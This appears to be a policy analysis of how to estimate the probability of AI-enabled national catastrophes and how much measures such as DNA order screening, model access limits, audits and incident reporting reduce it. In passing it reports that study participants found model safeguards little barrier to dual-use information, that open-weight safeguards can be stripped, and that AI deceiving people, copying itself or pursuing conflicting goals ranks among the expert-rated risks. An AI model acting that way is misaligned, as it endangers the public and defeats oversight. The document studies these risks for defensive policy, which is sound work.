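Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting for AI an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from fictional terrorist attacks. In one attack, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the government specifies the wind speed and direction. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway planned with AI's help. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would separately estimate how often such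 an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with those for real events, publish the result and repeat the process with a new story.

To combine the figures, they use a model from insurance called a compound Poisson process. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes of one kind arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. An event that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $50 million a year. Now take an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and has only a 20% chance of thinking of this event. On average, she will underestimate the yearly loss by 80% of that amount, or $40 million.

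The proof that speculation improves the estimate assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, but these cancel out over many stories, and real errors might not. Most people can't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 10 million, so underwriters might give every strange story a rate of at least one in 10,000 a year. After 500 stories, the total would be about 5% a year, even if every story were practically impossible.

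Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology without good reason. To guard against this, they would keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the underwriters feel free to call a story wildly improbable. This should help, but it would not correct a bias that all the underwriters shared.

A precise scenario helps an insurer calculate losses, but a bombing on a particular street corner at a particular time has almost no chance of happening. The useful rate is for all similar attacks, so someone has to decide which attacks count as similar and avoid counting the same attack under two scenarios. The basic model also assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI, although Carpenter and colleagues extend it to risks that begin at different times.

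The evidence that the method would work for AI is mathematical, and its AI examples are hypothetical. Carpenter and colleagues write that the best way to find out whether the method has value is to try it. The insurance exercise is only a partial precedent, because the government mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost them, while the harder question for AI is how often an attack would happen. Governments could sensibly adopt the story-writing now to find gaps in their threat models, but they should wait for evidence before relying on the total.

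### What an explicit chain is good for

Even a badly wrong chain can help people settle a disagreement. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see where they differ. Suppose Anna's estimate of the yearly rate of the invented attack is 20 times Ben's. When they compare their chains, they find that they differ only on the chance of getting the weapon to work, which Anna puts at 30% and Ben at 1.5%. They now know that another study of planning would not bring them closer, but a trial of skilled teams doing harmless laboratory work might.

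The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it is also more reliable than either rate alone. In the invented attack, AI multiplied the rate by 5.6 whether the chance of obtaining materials was 30% or 3%, because that step is the same in both chains and cancels out. An analyst could take the baseline rate from historical records and use the chain only to estimate the ratio. This works for older kinds of attack that AI makes easier, but not for new ones, which have no baseline.

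Legislators can also use a chain to choose where to intervene. On a single route, halving the probability of any step halves the rate of catastrophe, so they can look for the step that is cheapest to make harder. In the invented attack, controls on materials might be a better choice than restrictions on AI advice, even though AI does not affect that step. But legislators should first check whether attackers could use different materials, in which case the controls would close only one of several routes.

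## Estimating probability from expert judgement

Analysts who build a chain of causes still need to ask people for many of the numbers. They can also skip the chain and ask directly how likely a catastrophe is, using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Published estimates for AI range from one in 10,000 to more than one in five for roughly the same five years. Much of that gap comes from differences in the questions, and some from how the organisers combined the replies.

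### How an elicitation works

The organisers first write a question whose answer can later be checked, such as "Before 2032, will an event to which AI materially contributed kill more than 1,000 people in the United States within a year of its start?" Someone would still have to decide whether AI's contribution was material, so the organisers should name a judge in advance.

Some organisers let the panel itself decide whether a forecast event has happened, which at least gives an answer where no official statistic does. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of 339 AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists gave the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists.

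The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) criticises a related question for asking what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each description of AI progress, which is different from asking how probable each description is. A forecaster who is 80% sure that progress will be slow might expect 99% of the panel to say so in 2030, because by then the panel will have seen what happened.

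The choice of panel matters as much as the question. Domain experts understand the technology, but people who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, are good at judging probabilities but may know little about viruses or software. A sensible survey recruits both groups and reports their answers separately.

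Forecasting training can be short. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, gave its forecasters about an hour of reading on base rates, updating on new evidence, common biases and calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

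Panellists first answer alone, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't influence everyone else. They then read one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. In a Delphi study they do this anonymously over several rounds, as the experts did in RAND's study of policy options. The exchange is especially good at catching misunderstandings. For example, a panellist who gave 40% because she had counted injuries as deaths can correct her estimate. Agreement in the final round is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may move towards the group without learning anything.

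### Combining the answers

Suppose seven experts give these probabilities for the same catastrophe within five years: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 25%. The organisers could report the mean, the median (the middle answer) or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the last of these, they convert each probability p to odds, which are p / (1 − p), and combine the odds of all n experts:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

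They then convert the result back to a probability using the formula odds / (1 + odds). The table also shows what happens if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Method | Result | Highest answer is 50% instead of 25% | Lowest answer is one in a million instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.4% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

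The mean of the seven answers is almost eleven times the median. The mean is the right summary for a legislature that thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, since a one in seven chance that the true figure is 25% adds 3.6 percentage points. But one careless answer can determine most of it. The median has the opposite weakness, because the three most worried experts could all switch to 90% without changing it.

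The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* had to leave out several forecasters who put the risk of human extinction at exactly zero.

Organisers sometimes also "extremize" the combined figure, or move it away from 50%. They do so because if several people have different evidence pointing the same way, the group should be more confident than its average member. The Good Judgment Project's best predictions were extremized forecasts from small teams of superforecasters. But an adjustment that is mild for ordinary questions can be drastic for rare events. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 moves 70% to 78%, but cuts the invented panel's 1.1% to 0.12%. Nobody has enough resolved forecasts of catastrophes to know whether that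 cut would make the estimate more accurate.

A government should therefore ask for each expert's answer. If it needs one number to calculate expected loss, the mean is the most defensible, provided the organisers have checked the reasons behind the highest answers.

### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a three-round Delphi study that MIT researchers led between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. They answered only about risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

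For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five grades of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm exceeded 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations it exceeded 10% for only five, but it stayed above 5% for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

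| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from a system's abilities, such as deceiving people or copying itself, whether somebody misuses the system or it malfunctions. The other two risks above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

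These five are not the five most likely to cause catastrophe, because average severity also depends on the lower grades. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's had about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual, a higher chance than false information had.

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and the intervals do not show that range of opinion. They also do not correct for any error that most of the experts shared.

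### What the MIT figures measure

The study's top grade, which starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is poorly suited to identifying national catastrophes. The collapse of a country's infrastructure falls in the grade below, as does an authoritarian takeover unless it is global or permanent. Yet $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a loss shared by many countries could reach the top grade even if none of them would call its share a catastrophe. The money scale also has a gap, because a $50 billion loss is above the "severe" range and below the "catastrophic" one.

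The researchers acknowledge that the examples within a grade may not be equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest grade that any type of harm reached, so a low threshold for one type of harm could raise the estimated probability for a whole risk.

The wording also leaves open whether losses must come from a single event, since experts were asked how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" a risk over five years. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion even if no single attack were a disaster. Some experts may have imagined a single shock, but at least one seems to have thought in yearly totals, writing that discrimination by AI would be hard to keep below $20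 billion annually.

This could help explain why raters gave AI's environmental harm the same 12% chance of catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks once mitigations were in place. Another possible explanation is that only the 34 people who considered themselves experts on environmental harm rated it.

It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. One expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the difference from a world without it. A reader of *New paper*, the study's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly asked whether AI had increased the risks or had merely become associated with everything. This can't be determined from the published figures, so a government should not treat them as AI's marginal contribution.

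Nor can anyone add the 24 risks together. If each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

But the risks overlap. A biological weapon that a terrorist designed with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Weak regulation and competition between developers are causes of disasters, so the same disaster could count under those headings too. If all 24 risks described the same possible event, the combined chance would still be 5%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

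The study reports averages across the panel, and as with the invented panel, an average can hide disagreement. An average of 5% could mean that everyone said 5%, or that nine in ten people said 0% and the rest said 50%. Asking people to divide 100 points among five boxes may also push the numbers up, because an even split would put 20 points on catastrophe. Every risk stayed above 5%, including exposure to toxic content, which suggests some effect of this kind.

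The researchers acknowledge other limits of the panel. The experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. A single sentence described the scenario with mitigations, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The researchers describe the results as a summary of expert belief, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study is more useful for learning which dangers experts take seriously than for estimating how often those dangers will produce a national catastrophe.

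### Other panels and other thresholds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set a far higher threshold, defining a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the institute brought together experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. They worked in teams, tried to persuade one another and could win money for good forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge on most of the risks.

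*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 12% probability of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. For 2030, the MIT researchers put the estimates from such tournaments at 0.01–0.35%. Their own estimate is 21.5%, but the tournaments used a death threshold 800 times higher and did not count a financial loss alone, so the figures need not conflict.

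The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) allows a closer comparison because its panel answered questions about both large and small disasters in May and June 2026. The smaller disaster was an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of 16–18% by 2031.

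Any single event that killed a million people or did $100 billion in damage would also count under the institute's lower threshold. The institute's figure should therefore be higher than the MIT one, yet it is slightly lower than the MIT panel's probability for dangerous capabilities alone. The MIT panel could also count intangible harms and perhaps losses that built up over several years, which may explain the discrepancy. If not, at least one of the panels is wrong. The institute's question is the better guide to the probability of a bounded event, because it is about a single event and covers all the ways AI might cause it.

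The table compares the estimates. Its epidemic figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in which the median estimate from 46 biology and biosecurity experts was a risk of 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill. The table converts these to five-year probabilities, assuming a constant annual rate.

| Panel | Event | Period | Probability |
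|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100bn damage | to 2031 | about 16–18% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | epidemic caused by people, 100,000 deaths | five years | 1.5%, or 7.3% with the AI skills |
| MIT, dangerous capabilities only | a million deaths, $100bn or comparable intangible harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Tournaments | AI kills about 10% of humanity | to 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
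| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | to 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid |

In the institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of the larger disaster by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. Both figures are below the 12% that experts gave in 2022. AI had advanced enormously in between, so the difference probably reflects who was on each panel.

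The median expert on the 2026 panel attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. People who gave AI a large share argued that it would be involved in almost every route to catastrophe. By that reasoning, some of the catastrophes they attributed to AI would have happened without it.

Financial thresholds can affect a forecast more than death thresholds. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025, the median of its 135 forecasters was 75% and the mean was 64%. The question excluded deliberate attacks and required more deaths than the institute's, yet its probability was about four times as high. The most obvious explanation is that its financial threshold was 100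 times lower.

None of these questions about deaths or damage concerned a single country. Asking a panel directly about harm to one country would be easier to defend than converting the global answers. The institute has shown that direct questions can work even for harm with no death toll. It asked how many of the world's ten largest economies an established index would class as authoritarian in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among them would be reclassified as authoritarian by then.

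### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved, out of 172 in total. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

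| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups had almost identical scores. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to remove 30 to 60 times the amount of carbon dioxide they actually removed from the air in 2024. So the forecasters did not underestimate every technology, and nobody could correct their AI forecasts by making all their predictions more ambitious.

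Later forecasts had the same problem. In the biosecurity study, the median respondent expected AI models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that models already matched the team. The experts' higher figure of 1.5% a year depended partly on a capability that models already had.

The median forecast of the tournament's participants was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The same rule would predict no AI catastrophe every year and would score very well until one happened.

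Accuracy on the short questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a government can't use it to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. The forecasting record does show that any low estimate that depends on slow AI progress needs checking against recent results. The MIT figures need the same check, because the experts gave their final answers before the tests and agent incidents of 2026.

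### Why a good record may not carry over to rare events

Showing that someone is good at estimating small probabilities takes a very long record. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each, and none of them happens. The chance of this is 37% if her estimates are right, and 90% if the true probability of each event is 0.1%. A hundred forecasts therefore provide only modest evidence about whether her estimates are ten times too high.

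Such errors also barely affect a forecaster's score under common scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On average, a forecaster who says p when the true probability is q adds (p − q)² to her score. Saying 60% instead of 50% adds 0.01. Saying 1% instead of 0.1% adds about 0.00008, less than 1/120 as much, although the second mistake would make an expected loss ten times too large. A forecaster could therefore have an outstanding record on elections without having learned to tell one in 100 from one in 1,000.

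People can underestimate or overestimate small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events, but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them, as an elicitation does. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* adds that people avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, and that this tendency can carry over to group averages. Part of the reason is that if the true probability is 0.1%, an answer can be too low by at most 0.1 percentage points, but too high by 5 or 20.

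The format of the question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. It then gave people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The format may affect specialists' answers less than the public's, but organisers should test this.

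*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that we can't estimate the odds of extinction from AI using past events, because nothing similar has happened. The argument is persuasive for extinction but weaker for a national catastrophe, because we can estimate parts of that probability from records of past disasters. Experts still have to judge how much AI changes each part, though, and they have predicted AI's progress poorly.

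### What partly helps

Comparing a probability with familiar small risks can help panellists give more considered answers. A panellist who gives an AI-assisted attack a 0.5% chance a year could learn that this is about 75 times the yearly chance of the largest class of volcanic eruption, and decide whether she believes the attack is that much more likely. But the examples can also shift answers towards their own probabilities, as the lightning survey suggests. To test for this, organisers could give each half of the panel a different set of examples and publish both results. If the medians differed by a factor of 100, readers would know to give little weight to either.

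Linking the catastrophe to an earlier event is more promising. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The institute later planned to ask such opponents to agree beforehand on short-term questions whose answers would change their minds.

Suppose Anna gives a catastrophic cyber attack a 10% chance within five years and Ben gives it 0.5%. They agree to watch whether, before 2028, criminals use AI to black out a whole region for a day.

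| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the regional blackout | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 19% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 4% | 0.26% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 10% | 0.5% |

Anna's estimate is now 20 times Ben's. If the blackout happens, it will be about four times Ben's. If it doesn't, it will still be about 15 times Ben's, but Anna's own estimate will have fallen by more than half. Both have committed to these changes before knowing the result, which will also show whose forecast of the blackout was better.

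Organisers can also score forecasters on many intermediate events, such as the number of nationally significant cyber incidents next year or the date when a model completes a new test range. Twenty such questions a year would give each person a record of 100 forecasts within five years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists the trade-off between rigour and relevance among the challenges of such work, and it applies here because the events that happen often enough to score are usually several steps away from a catastrophe. A forecaster could predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about how many capable attackers would want to black out a country, or how quickly engineers would restore power.

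## Estimating how far a policy lowers the probability

A policy's risk reduction is the probability of a catastrophe without the policy minus the probability with it, for the same threshold, period and country. If a country has a 2% chance over five years of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and a law would lower that to 1.5%, the reduction is half a percentage point. Nobody can observe this number, even afterwards, because the country either passes the law or doesn't. Analysts have to estimate it from things they can observe, such as how many companies obey a rule and how often the rule stops a test attack.

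### What a reduction can consist of

A law that lowers a risk from 2% to 1.5% achieves an absolute reduction of half a percentage point and a relative reduction of 25%. Relative figures can make a small change sound large, since a law that cuts a risk from 0.02% to 0.01% has halved it. But they are useful when people disagree about the baseline. If Anna puts the risk of a catastrophic cyber attack at 10% and Ben puts it at 0.5%, they may still agree that a law would remove a quarter of it. The absolute reduction would then be 2.5 percentage points by Anna's estimate and 0.125 by Ben's.

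A policy can lower the probability of passing a threshold by making an attack less likely, less harmful or quicker to recover from. Suppose an attack would cause a 12-day blackout costing Britain £1 billion a day. Spare transformers that let crews restore power in eight days would keep the loss below the catastrophic level of £10 billion, even if the attack were as likely as before. Similarly, if deaths per attack follow a power law with an exponent of 2, halving the deaths in every attack halves the number of attacks above a high threshold, just as halving the total number of attacks would.

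### A formula for the effect

For a policy that makes attacks less likely, a simple model is

new rate = old rate × [1 − coverage × compliance × effectiveness × (1 − displacement)]

Coverage is the share of the risk that comes from people or transactions the policy applies to. Compliance is the share of those covered who follow the rules, and effectiveness is the share of the risk that the rules remove when people follow them. Displacement is the part of the prevented risk that returns through other actors, models, methods or countries.

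Suppose a catastrophe has a rate of 1% a year, and a policy has coverage of 0.7, compliance of 0.9, effectiveness of 0.6 and displacement of 0.3. The policy removes only 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.3), or about 26%, of the risk, even though all four values sound respectable. The rate falls to about 0.74% a year, and the ten-year probability falls from 9.5% to 7.1%.

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

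| Factor | Value in the example | Ten-year probability if it is 0.2 worse | Ten-year probability if it is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.7 | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Compliance | 0.9 | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Effectiveness | 0.6 | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Displacement | 0.3 | 7.8% | 6.0% |

Effectiveness matters most here because it is the weakest factor and has the most room to improve. Compliance is already high, so stricter enforcement would achieve little. For another policy, a different factor could matter most. If displacement were 0.9, the ten-year probability would be 9.2% and the policy would have almost no effect, however well companies complied.

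Coverage is the easiest factor to get wrong because it must be measured as a share of the risk. A rule that covers 90% of customers may cover very little of the risk if terrorists are mostly among the other 10%. The formula also treats the four factors as independent, but a gap in coverage may make displacement easy. Displacement can exceed 1 if a policy pushes attackers towards something worse.

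### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check the sequence and the customer before shipping an order. This screening targets the stage at which an attacker obtains materials. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes a comparison of screening with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to the ventilated cabinets used for handling infectious material. None looked as promising, because almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA.

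On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and report flagged orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening tools. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, so it has a strong reason to comply.

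The main weakness is coverage, since privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but objects to the funding condition and the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't apply outside the US or cover DNA-making machines already in laboratories. She also notes that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

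How much risk the policy covers depends largely on whether certified suppliers screen all their customers or only the federally funded ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The estimate of half is for rules that cover the whole American market, and the November policy does not cover all of it.

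Suppose compliance is 0.9, effectiveness is 0.6 and displacement is 0.5. If suppliers screened everyone and the policy covered half the risk, it would prevent about 14% of the attacks that depend on ordered DNA. If they screened only federally funded customers, who might account for a tenth of the risk, it would prevent about 3%. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the suppliers' choice of whom to screen could matter more than anything in the policy's technical standards.

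IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model how the benefit of screening grows with the share of suppliers that screen. In the model, an attacker may be deterred, may find a supplier that doesn't screen, or may get caught and try again. Screening achieved almost nothing when only a few suppliers did it, and the benefit rose quickly only once more than 50–60% of suppliers screened. IFP recommends a target of 80%.

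Patchy screening does little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and an attacker tries up to five suppliers chosen at random.

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker stopped if refusals have no consequences | Attacker stopped if the first refusal leads to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | 18% |
| 50% | 2% | 45% |
| 80% | 19% | 72% |
| 100% | 59% | 90% |

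If a refused order has no consequences, it takes five refusals in a row to stop an attacker, so a few careless suppliers cancel most of the protection the others provide. If refusals are reported, one can be enough. The new policy's requirement to report flagged orders may therefore be as important as the screening itself, provided the police follow up quickly.

IFP argues for partial coverage of DNA screening by citing LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a terrorist may need only one successful purchase, while a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter if 2% of cars have them. IFP also finds that low screening coverage achieves almost nothing, which suggests that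 DNA screening can't rely on the same effect.

The target of 80% will also be hard to reach. By IFP's count, 25% of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33% are in China and 11% are in the European Union. American and European laws together would directly cover only 36% of these suppliers. The EU may adopt its rules in 2027. Mehta and Hopkins report that China has no national screening policy, although its largest suppliers say they screen voluntarily.

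The best direct evidence comes from test orders, and it is discouraging. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 study in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised sequences from which the 1918 influenza virus could be reconstructed. The suppliers' trade consortium objected that the companies knew the orders came from respected MIT laboratories and had checked the customers properly. This is fair, because the companies might have refused a stranger. The study is therefore better evidence that sequence screening was weak than that anyone could have bought the sequences.

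Even a perfect test would measure only whether an order gets past screening. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody can compare the number of attacks before and after screening began. Screening may also become less effective as AI improves. NTI warns that AI design tools could soon produce working biological agents whose sequences match nothing on a watchlist. Suppliers would then have to judge what a sequence does.

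### Limits on dangerous model capabilities

Developers can limit access to dangerous capabilities by training a model to refuse certain requests, adding filters, or offering the full version only to approved users. These measures act on the stages where attackers need knowledge or software. They can remove no more risk than AI adds. In the invented attack from the earlier chain-of-causes example, AI raised the yearly rate from 0.00024 to 0.00135, so perfect limits would cut the higher rate by 82%. If AI had raised the original rate by only 10%, perfect limits would cut the new rate by about 9%.

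The evidence on how well such limits work is mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested people with little biological training on computer-based tasks and concluded that language models can let such people perform at or above expert level. Scale AI, a company that helped run the study, reports in a summary that nearly 90% of participants found the models' safeguards no meaningful barrier to getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses.

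This result does not mean that safeguards fail 90% of the time against terrorists. Developers may deliberately allow much of this information because students and doctors need it too. The participants also never had to use what they learned in a laboratory, and most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at laboratory work even with the safety filters switched off. A better test would measure how often people obtain the few pieces of information that matter most for a weapon, and whether that information changes what they can do in a laboratory. There is no public evidence that access limits have prevented a catastrophic attack.

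Open-weight models make these limits much harder to maintain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no later law can recall the copies. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so limits on closed models might cover most of the risk from a new capability in its first months but very little a year later.

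Foreign developers cause the same problem even sooner. A country can ban its own companies from publishing dangerous models, but an attacker there can download one from abroad. DNA is easier to control because it is a physical product. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants. A government can't put the same pressure on a developer that gives its model away, because that developer has no paying customers.

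### When a policy only delays the risk

Suppose a dangerous capability creates a 1% annual risk of catastrophe as soon as it becomes widely available, and access limits delay its wide availability by six months. The limits lower the probability of catastrophe from about 1% to 0.5% over the first year, but only from 9.5% to 9.1% over ten years. Sponsors who quoted only the one-year figure would be correct, but they would mislead readers about the policy's long-term effect.

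A delay does more good if people use the time to prepare defences. Suppose new vaccines and better monitoring will be ready on a fixed date and will then remove most of the risk. A six-month delay then means six months less exposure before that date, which can prevent an attack instead of postponing it. IFP makes this argument for DNA screening, which it sees as a way to gain time until defences are widely available. But if developers and governments would start work on the defences only after the capability had spread, a delay would postpone them too, and most of the benefit would disappear.

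Policies are often late. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and the policy does not take full effect until October 2027. An estimate for the five years from November 2026 should therefore assume that the policy does little to lower the probability during the nearly one-fifth of the period before that date.

### Mandatory independent audits

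An audit can reduce risk only if the auditor finds a weakness, the developer fixes it, and the weakness would otherwise have contributed to a disaster. In the formula, audits raise compliance with another rule or that rule's effectiveness. If compliance in the original example were only 0.6, the ten-year probability would be 7.9%. Audits that raised compliance to 0.9 would lower the probability to 7.1%, but they would have to correct three quarters of all violations.

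No study has shown that audits of AI developers make a catastrophe less likely. Experts in RAND's Delphi study gave audits a low rating, but it mainly reflected desirability and feasibility, so it is not evidence either way. The Belfer Center at Harvard University proposes that governments license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards on frontier models, but its proposal does not measure the policy's effect.

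The best evidence comes from another field, pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

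The experiment supports the idea that audits can change what companies do, and it gives a reason not to let AI developers pick and pay their auditors. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI. An auditor can easily measure a factory's emissions but may not know how to find a dangerous capability that a model shows only under unusual conditions. The Gujarat auditors also had a fixed legal limit to check against, whereas many AI developers have not defined how much risk is acceptable.

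### Incident reporting

After something goes wrong at one company, incident reporting helps others fix the same weakness before it causes a disaster. Suppose ten companies use agents with the same flaw, and at each company the flaw has a one in 10,000 chance per month of causing a catastrophe. If every company takes a year to discover the flaw, the total probability of a catastrophe is about 1.2%. If one company discovers it after three months and warns the others, and all ten fix it immediately, the probability is about 0.3%.

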